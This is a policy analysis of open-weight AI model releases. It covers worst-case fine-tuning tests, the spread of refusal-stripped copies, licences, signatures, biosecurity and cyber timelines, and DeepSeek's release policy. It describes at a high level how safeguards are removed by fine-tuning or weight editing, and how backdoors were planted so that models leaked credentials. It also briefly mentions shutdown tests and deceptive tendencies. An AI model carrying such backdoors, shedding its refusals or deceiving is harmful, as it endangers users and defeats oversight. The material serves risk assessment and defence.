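OpenAI imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least a tenth of the cost of training gpt-oss-120b, which would be about $10 million at $5 per chip-hour. Most research on tamper resistance tests far weaker attackers, who spend tens or hundreds of dollars.

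The researchers first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. They also trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another at hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions. They did this with the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They did not release any of the altered copies.

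They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
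|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how in biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biology | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting laboratory work | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
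| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Testing only the released version isn't enough. The clearest evidence comes from the questions that required long written answers, where the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned copy beat the human experts' score of about 20%. At finding errors in protocols, even the fine-tuned copy scored below the experts' 54%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser.

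Fine-tuning for cyberattacks achieved very little because the original model had never refused the cyber tasks. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too soon. Other methods of raising the score added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical in private but would be hard to hide on someone else's network.

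The study also gives a rough indication of how well OpenAI's data filtering worked. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the open-weight model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It had not cut the data in this way for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. With refusals trained out of both, the two did about equally well in biology, so the cuts apparently had little effect. The models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the matched pairs in *Deep Ignorance*, but it suggests that a developer can filter its data and gain little protection.

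The study probably understated the worst case because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody trained the model on the documents that the filter had removed. But the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so gpt-oss's lead over them looks larger than it would if they had.

### The decision and its review

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might increase the biological capability of open models, but only slightly. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025.

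The independent evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the methods beforehand and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI says it adopted. Among the resulting changes, OpenAI reran the protocol test because an earlier version had overstated the models' scores.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI said it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This is a serious gap because o3 was already close to High. It had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI had treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July. A score a little below o3's is reassuring only if o3 was safely below the threshold, which outsiders can't check.

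The review was also limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though METR says this requirement did not change its conclusions. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or about actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to use.

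### What has changed since August 2025

Both comparisons behind the release decision are now out of date. In the 2025 tests, no model completed a simulated network without hints, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated networks. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, and CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the updates reached users.

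Closed models have also improved, so a developer that announced today that its open model was weaker than o3 would be claiming very little. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025, five months after OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High. The best open models may therefore have already passed OpenAI's High threshold for biology, but developers would need to run a worst-case test on those models to find out. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to release them safely.

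The result for gpt-oss itself is also dated. Its weights are the same, but an attacker can now use better training data, better software for running agents, and AI agents that do much of the engineering. OpenAI could repeat the test with today's methods, but it couldn't withdraw the model if the result changed. A worst-case test should therefore allow for improvements in attackers' methods after release. Nobody has a good way to predict how large those improvements will be, but the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that the test should allow a wide margin.

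### Risk compared with what is already public

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than it had for its earlier releases, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. If S is everything already available to an attacker and R(S) is the resulting risk, the marginal risk of a new model m is

R(S with m) − R(S).

If S already includes a model that is just as useful to attackers, the difference is close to zero. This reasoning is sensible within limits, because withholding a weak model while stronger ones are free to download would deprive honest users of it and barely hinder criminals.

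It is hard to decide which capabilities to count as already available to attackers. Zhang notes that developers can't compare marginal risks properly without a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. Closed models are the hardest case, because an attacker can use them only through a host that may block the request or close the account. In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the hosted model. But counting all of that ability as already available assumes that o3's safeguards hardly work, which makes any new open model seem to add less than it does.

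Models with the same test score can also pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how often they make things up and how easily people can run or fine-tune them. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single high-end chip, so it could add risk even if a much larger open model gets the same score.

A developer that uses only public tests may misjudge both its own model and the models it uses as a baseline. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models about 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One possible reason is that training data includes some of the public questions.

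### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer follows the rule that a release may raise the existing risk by no more than a small amount t. Let R₀ be the risk before a series of releases and Rₙ the risk after n of them. The total increase is the sum of the separate steps:

Rₙ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁).

If each of n releases adds at most t, the total increase can still reach n × t, and the rule sets no limit on n. For example, suppose the best public model scores 50 on an invented scale of dangerous capability, and the danger line is at 70. If each release may add up to three points, the sixth can bring the best public model to 68 and the seventh to 71. The public can then download a model that is over the line, even though every developer has followed the rule.

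Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit on absolute risk would have stopped the seventh release. Such a limit needs a published threshold, but OpenAI has not published one.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the cumulative trend regularly. But their framework recommends only light testing for open models well below the closed frontier, which is a related weakness because that frontier keeps moving. A model a year behind it at the end of 2027 will be about as capable as the strongest closed models of late 2026, which can already break into AISI's hardened cyber range. It would be odd to test such a model lightly just because stronger ones exist.

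Published models also stay in the baseline permanently, but the risk can still fall if defences improve. Tse and colleagues would set thresholds partly by how much harm a society can withstand. Better software security or screening of DNA orders could therefore make a given model safe enough to release, but only if those improvements are in place before its release.

### When an equal model already exists

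Critics of restrictions reply that a single developer has little control over the baseline. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere. If three equally capable models are already free to download, withholding a fourth does almost nothing to stop a criminal, but it deprives researchers of another model to study and companies of another to run on their own machines.

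A release may add little risk if equally dangerous models are already available, but this argument does not justify releasing the first such model. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous unpublished models. Each can predict that the other will publish soon and conclude that its own release will add nothing, but whichever publishes first adds the entire increase in risk. If the rival would have taken six months longer than expected, defenders lose six months to prepare. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore be able to name a model that people can already download and show that it is as useful to an attacker as the new one.

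The argument is also weaker for a group of developers than for one. If each believes that restraint is pointless because the others will publish anyway, they all publish, even if all would have preferred a common limit. CFG, a European think tank, notes that developers now make these decisions on their own judgement alone, with no shared standards.

### How rarely developers run these tests

Most releases come with no worst-case evidence. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review published in May, argues that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open-weight models. It proposes four practices, labelled PE1 to PE4, for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to those risks. The review examined 37 families of open models released between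 the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none. How worrying this is depends partly on how many of the 37 were capable enough to need such testing.

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 for their review of open-weight risk management, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. For six families, the documentation described at least briefly how the developer had curated training data for safety. None of it mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of a tampered version. Developers may have run tests they didn't publish, but outsiders can't take those into account.

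Developers have few agreed methods for running such tests. Most research covers fine-tuning, but people can also weaken safeguards by merging models, compressing them or editing their weights directly. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet used deliberate attacks of these other kinds to test defences designed to resist tampering. Trying every attack at every setting would take too many resources, and nobody knows which few attacks could represent the rest.

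Researchers also disagree on whether to measure an attacker's effort in training steps, tokens, computing power or human labour, and a safeguard can look strong on one measure and weak on another. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, look much stronger when the attack is measured in steps than in dollars. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may miss real dangers or add superficial safeguards that only produce good scores.

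A model whose developer filtered a subject out of its training data may also search badly for documents about that subject, since human experts search in their own field better than novices do. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had tested this directly in large models. Until someone does, a developer can't assume that the gap in the model's knowledge will remain once the model can search the internet.

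### What to look for in a release report

Outside readers should check which version of the model produced each result. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing scores both with and without safeguards, because scores without them better indicate what an unrestricted attacker could do. The two scores can differ greatly, as they did in the shutdown tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. For an open model, developers should also report results after a determined attempt at fine-tuning.

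The developer's report should describe the budget, expertise and kind of data available to the simulated attacker. It should also show how the scores changed as the developer put in more effort. If the scores were still rising when the testers stopped, the worst case is probably higher than the published figure. METR asked OpenAI for this kind of evidence, and also asked it to separate tasks the model refused from tasks it could not do.

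A developer that claims a release adds little risk should report which models it used as a baseline, when they were released and whether the testers fine-tuned them too. It should also compare the new model with a fixed threshold that it published before the tests began.

Independent testing is much more useful if the testers have the weights. The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors who can only send requests to a model and read the answers can't assess what happens when someone modifies it. It also helps to know who chose the questions, how long the testers had and whether the developer could veto what they published. METR's review of gpt-oss was narrow, but it is more useful because METR clearly disclosed the review's limits.

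Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of the attack would help people repeat it. OpenAI withheld the altered models and most details of its method but published scores, uncertainty ranges and a description of the attacker it assumed. Other developers could do the same without helping anyone build a weapon. They could also state in advance which result would stop the release, so that readers could tell whether the test could have changed the decision.

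## What can still be done once copies have spread?

Once people have private copies of a model, nobody can take those copies back or restore their safeguards. Platforms can make altered versions harder to find, hosting companies can filter what passes through the copies they run, and a digital signature can show whether a file is the original. None of this stops someone who already runs an altered copy at home. The defences that still work against that person are outside the model, such as DNA suppliers checking their orders or software companies fixing flaws before an attacker can use them.

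### How a released model travels

A developer usually uploads the weights to a platform such as Hugging Face. The official file has all the model-level safeguards, but it is too large for many people to run. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and at 16 bits per weight they would take up about 640 gigabytes. Volunteers therefore publish compressed versions that store each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up about 160 gigabytes. Other people merge models, in the simplest case by averaging their weights, or fine-tune a model for a new purpose, and publish the result.

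In joint guidance from October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can damage its protections and leave its performance intact, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard by accident, and it would not notice if it checked only whether the compressed model still does its job. Gaps in the model's knowledge should survive compression better than refusals do, because storing the weights less precisely doesn't teach the model anything. Merging the model with another could fill a gap if the other model has learned the missing subject.

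After several such changes, it may be hard to tell a model's origins from its name. Nvidia built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family and others on its own or Meta's. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a Cisco study of the Nemotron and Qwen families, looks for such relationships by comparing models' weights and, separately, their behaviour. A reliable method would let a platform find the descendants of a dangerous model even if the uploaders didn't say where they came from.

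Many copies end up with inference providers, which can add safeguards back. The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance recommends input and output filters, limits on access and request numbers, and human oversight. A host can update these safeguards within hours of learning about a new kind of misuse. Retraining a model and distributing new weights is slow, and users may ignore the new version.

### How many altered copies there are

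In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed using one common method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. By October, a search for the method's name returned more than 8,000, CBS News reported. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has a version altered this way.

Altered copies also appear quickly. Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Anthropic made its own to test the method, and the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another. The model's scientific ability stayed broadly similar. GLM-5.3 is several times larger than any model in the TamperBench comparison, so this is some of the best evidence so far that a model's size does not protect its refusals.

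The listing counts are a poor measure of danger. One altered model can account for many listings, because people upload it at several levels of compression. Many of the models may be too weak to help with anything serious, and some still refuse harmful requests. The counts also leave out private copies and models altered by other methods. Part of the growth in listings may reflect growth in the platform. It had about 3.27 million public models in late November (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), so the 8,000 listings make up about 0.25% of the total.

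Download counts are also an unreliable measure of how far a model has spread. In spring 2026, criminals uploaded a fake version of an OpenAI open-weight model to Hugging Face. The fake installed software that steals passwords and other data. Within 18 hours it was the site's top trending model, with about 244,000 downloads. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers probably inflated the number to make the model look trustworthy.

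Nobody can count what people do with altered models on their own computers. WXXI News describes one person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing, but also notes that police may use such models to simulate terrorist attacks. These anecdotes show that both uses are plausible, but not how common either is.

### Removing a listing

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits material designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. The platform can remove such material and permanently close the uploader's account, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. It is less clear whether the policy covers a model altered to stop refusing requests, since the person who altered it may not have designed it for attacks.

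Hugging Face's enforcement has been inconsistent. In early October 2026, it removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In November, another altered version by the same creator was still available to anyone who accepted certain conditions, and so were other people's models that were openly marketed for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed the first model and left the others.

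A rule about purpose is also hard to enforce because a model's purpose depends mostly on how its creator describes it. A creator who drops the word "offensive" from a model's name may be able to publish the same weights. A rule based on what the model does when tested would be harder to avoid, but it would also catch models that security researchers use legitimately, and the platform would have to test thousands of uploads.

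Removed models often reappear elsewhere. In 2025, the image-model platform Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded copies to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). Civitai had given uploaders short notice before deleting the models, which helped users save them. A platform that removes a dangerous model would do better to give no notice, though it would then have less chance to correct mistakes.

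Removing copies still has some value. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this differs from offering stripped models to everyone. Removal would probably have little effect on the most capable models, because their altered versions attract people willing to keep their own copies.

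### Licences and hosting companies

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the weights for almost any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai therefore can't rely on the licence to object to an altered copy.

A stricter licence could forbid weapons work or the removal of safeguards, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and go to court. The threat of a copyright claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. Licence terms work better on established companies, which have customers and assets to lose. A developer could, for example, require companies that sell access to its model to run filters and keep records. That would not affect private copies, but it could make large-scale misuse through commercial hosts harder.

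Companies that host open-weight models can still limit some misuse, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest models well. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a service, it limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai could keep those limits on its own service after it published the weights, but it couldn't impose them on other hosts. Users rejected by one host can try another, so the protection depends heavily on the least careful host.

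### What a signature can prove

To sign a model file, the developer first calculates its hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The developer then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that a downloaded file is the one the developer signed.

The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance advises companies to check a model's signature before they test its behaviour. Tests can miss a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one in an Alibaba model, which then leaked a software project's login credentials when triggered. In another experiment, researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights. Ordinary use might never reveal such a change, but a signature check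 would detect it immediately.

A signature can verify where a model came from, which a familiar name can't do. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker could take over the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under it. Software that still fetches the original model by name might then install the attacker's version automatically.

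Signatures help people who want the original model avoid altered copies. They don't stop anyone from altering a model, and someone looking for a version without refusals won't mind that the signature check fails. A valid signature also doesn't mean that the original is safe. The guidance recommends treating an unsigned model as an open risk, which is sensible for a bank or hospital but won't influence a criminal.

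Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker mentions, could help make signing routine. Hugging Face could mark files that carry a valid signature from the named developer and warn users about the rest. This would have made the fake OpenAI model easier to spot.

### Which controls reach a private copy

| Control | Who applies it | Effect on someone with a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a listing | The platform | None |
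| Licence terms | The developer, through the courts | Legally binding, but hard to enforce |
| Filters, monitoring and bans | The hosting company | None, unless the person also uses that host |
| Signing | The developer signs and the user checks | None, if the person wants an altered copy |
| Screening DNA orders | DNA suppliers | Can block an order, whatever model the person used |
| Fixing software flaws | Software makers and their customers | Removes the flaw, whatever model the person used |

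The last two controls work because an attacker has to do something outside the computer running the model. They also protect against people who use no AI or who trick a closed model into helping.

### Stopping a biological attack at a later step

In August 2026, RAND published a plan with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect signs of misuse and deter people from trying. Steph Guerra, who led the work, told Axios that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed and that the measures should reinforce one another.

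An invented example shows why layers help. If an attack has to get past three independent checks, and each check stops half of all attempts, the chance of passing all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

In practice, checks are not fully independent. A state laboratory that makes its own DNA avoids a supplier's checks, and it probably has the expertise to overcome other obstacles. Layered checks therefore work best against individuals and small groups, who have to rely on commercial suppliers.

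Managed access can protect future models and datasets, but it can't recover those that people have already downloaded. RAND is less worried about drug companies, which already keep much of their data private, than about open tools and data from universities. Guerra proposes large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiers of access similar to those Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for pathogen data. These controls would mean delays and paperwork for scientists.

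Gene synthesis screening happens later in the process, when someone orders custom DNA. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks the customer. The attacker's model makes no difference to this check unless it can design a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms become relatively easy to design. It says this is well beyond today's most advanced AI systems, but warns that it may become possible sooner than people expect and that work to expand the lists could fall behind.

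If an attacker gets past the supplier, routine testing of patients or sewage could reveal an unusual pathogen before hospitals fill up, giving officials more time to isolate cases and start work on treatments. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI tools for monitoring disease, diagnosing it and developing medical countermeasures. Models can therefore help defenders as well as attackers, although a treatment still has to be tested and manufactured.

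The commission also wants better microbial forensics, which uses traces in a pathogen to help identify where it came from. This could deter a government that fears retaliation, but would be less likely to deter someone who expects to die or wants the credit. RAND treats preparedness as a deterrent too. If a country can contain an outbreak quickly, an attack is less likely to achieve its aim, even if nobody can identify the attacker.

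These proposals are more developed in theory than in practice. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) collected earlier recommendations and arranged them by the steps an attacker would have to take. They found that researchers had done much more to evaluate the risks of AI models than to work out practical ways to reduce them.

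### How long defenders had after April 2026

For cyberattacks, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders a rough deadline. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, notes. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, so an open model of similar ability should have appeared between

April 7 + 4 months = August 7

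and

April 7 + 7 months = November 7.

Kimi K3, released shortly before this window, scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and planned to withhold the weights for two weeks, according to Axios. On that schedule, anyone could download them from about August 28, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

In exploit development, a model close to Mythos Preview appeared when expected. GLM-5.3 produced nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived".

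A broader measure suggests a later date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, scores only as high as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch puts those closed models in January or February, before the April jump. If that lag held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview across the whole index in October or November. The open model released in August had therefore caught up on one important skill, but perhaps not on everything an attacker needs.

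The calculation also assumes that developers keep trying to close the gap. Tencent and Moonshot chose to limit offensive cyber training in the models they launched in the autumn, which may have delayed a full equivalent. Such restraint could lengthen the next window, but a single developer that keeps training for offensive skill could end it.

Most organisations had less time than these dates suggest, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Those partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became public. Everyone else had to wait for software makers to write and test each fix, and then had to install it.

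### Faster repairs and AI for defenders

A published fix helps only people who install it, and attackers now need less time to take advantage of any delay. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. A company that installs updates once a month would be exposed for weeks to an attack that someone could prepare in a day.

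Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own software. They have some advantages over attackers because they can read private code, test it openly and fix what they find. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, it reported the browser flaws it found to the browser's maintainers. But small software projects may struggle to handle many more reports, and finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them adds to the danger if the details leak.

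A Lawfare commentary argues that governments should put less effort into export bans and mandatory safeguards and more into securing computer systems, because trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". This is right for models that are already public, since better computer security is the main protection left against people who misuse them. But delaying bad actors' access to other models is still useful. The partners who had Mythos Preview before August used the time to find thousands of flaws.

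The next deadline could come in the first half of 2027, if an open model matches the two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardened network by then. Infosecurity Magazine reports that those two models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a system. Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises organisations to disconnect services that don't need internet access and to take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. He also recommends passkeys, which are harder to steal than passwords, along with tested backups and practice in isolating and restoring systems after an attack.

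Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but much of it works even when an attacker exploits a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Help Net Security notes that no security staff were watching AISI's test network, so the models' success there is not evidence that they could evade a capable team. An organisation that can detect an intruder quickly and cut off the affected machines may still limit the damage.

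## When should weights be withheld, and who decides?

In most cases the developer still decides alone, although governments are starting to demand a say. The case for open release is strong in cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same models as attackers, but weaker in biology, where a defence can take years to build. A rule on withholding weights has to take effect before the files go online, and the developer's own government is best placed to enforce it. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has more control over them than the US government or the EU does.

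### The companies' letter

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed US officials, some of whom considered restricting Chinese open models. Much of the industry objected. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, had 77 signatories within days, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by August 3. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

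The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also consider it dangerous to rely on a few closed providers, because each is a single point of failure and outsiders may not notice when its model goes wrong. Open weights let many teams look for problems, as open-source software does. They also let a hospital or factory keep its data on its own machines, avoid dependence on one supplier and pay less for routine work.

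Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's agents is the best example of the defence argument for open weights. Its investigators turned to open models because the safeguards on closed ones blocked their work, and investigators can't wait while a vendor considers an exception. Using a hosted model would also have meant sending evidence of the attack to another company. A host could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. The case therefore shows that defenders need a model that will do this work, but not that everyone should be able to download one.

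Research on safeguards also supports the letter. EleutherAI, which signed it, helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and nearly everything known about tamper resistance comes from models whose weights researchers could change. But most of those models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so this research doesn't require developers to release their most capable models.

The letter is least convincing on timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is a reasonable standard for a product the seller can withdraw. But if the first demonstrated harm from an open model is serious, the developer can do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

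### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered on July 27 in a post on the company's website. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning US businesses from using Chinese ones. Such a ban would do little against misuse, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. It would mostly protect US developers from competition.

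Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. The laboratory trials give little sign that 2025 models could help an untrained person do this, so his argument applies mainly to stronger future models.

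The evidence on safeguards favours Amodei's position. Access to weights has helped researchers study safeguards, but it has done far more to help attackers remove them. The evidence on cyber defence is mixed, because partners with early access to Claude Mythos Preview benefited from a closed model while everyone else had to wait.

Amodei wants mandatory tests rather than a ban. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, would be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He suggests that newer methods, such as training a model in removable modules, might make open weights safer, and that tests should determine whether they do. The tests would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons is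 possible because it would also serve China's interests.

These positions match commercial interests fairly well. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic earns money by selling access to closed models, whereas chip companies gain when as many models as possible are in use. OpenAI fits less well, since it also sells access to closed models but signed the letter.

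The two sides are closer than the argument over a ban suggests. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" but endorses rigorous evaluation, and Amodei would allow most models to be released. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Mandatory testing would require the developer of a very capable model to produce evidence of safety before releasing it, while the letter's approach would require those who want a restriction to show harm first. Because release is irreversible, mandatory testing is the better approach, provided that it covers only the few models that might be dangerous.

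### DeepSeek's three levels

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which weights to release. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best existing ones and assigns it to one of three levels. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) describes the policy's conditions in most detail.

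| Level | The model's ability in that risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in the reference set | Pass the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier reference models | As for L2, and the analysis must find a documented margin of safety |

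A red line is the point at which DeepSeek considers a risk unacceptable. At L3, the company may publish the weights only if its analysis finds the remaining risk below that line with room to spare. The levels apply to each risk separately, so a model with an unremarkable overall ranking could be L1 for biology but still face the strictest test, L3, for hacking.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for the company's website or programming interface does not authorise a download. Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must also be tested without the filters its online service uses, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This matters because, in the shutdown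 tests of V4 Pro, the filters made the model look much safer than a downloaded copy would be.

At L2, DeepSeek says it will favour safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability. DeepSeek also promises to record how much risk each release adds, individually and cumulatively.

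Turning off the filters is only part of a worst-case test, because the model is still trained to refuse harmful requests. None of the published accounts describes a requirement to fine-tune a copy and test how dangerous it becomes. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek also gives weight to a model's tendencies, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. That distinction makes sense for a hosted model, but anyone with the weights can train a new tendency into their copy.

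### When rivals move the threshold

DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, so a model's level can change without any change to the model. A new model is L1 if it is less capable than the best open model, L2 if it at least matches the best open model but falls short of the closed frontier, and L3 if it matches or exceeds the closed frontier. A competitor's release can raise either threshold and so lower the model's level.

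Suppose DeepSeek had finished a model in early August 2026 that scored 50% on ExploitBench, the test of exploit-building described earlier. That score would have fallen between those of the best open model, Kimi K3 (32%), and the best closed model, Claude Mythos Preview (57.2%), so DeepSeek's model would have been L2 on this test. By September, the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, were public. DeepSeek's model would then have been L1, and DeepSeek could have published it without a red-line analysis. The choice of reference models matters as much. If DeepSeek had left out Mythos Preview because only selected partners could use it, the best remaining closed model would have been GPT-5.5, at about 41%, and DeepSeek's model would have been L3 in early August.

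DeepSeek's own releases have this effect too. Once DeepSeek publishes an L2 model, that model becomes part of the open baseline, and a slightly weaker successor is L1. The L1 rule then drops the red-line analysis in cases where the public baseline may already have crossed a red line. The usual defence is that withholding a model does little good when a better one is free to download. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities, and not only by how far they trail US ones. DeepSeek could do this by applying its red lines at every level.

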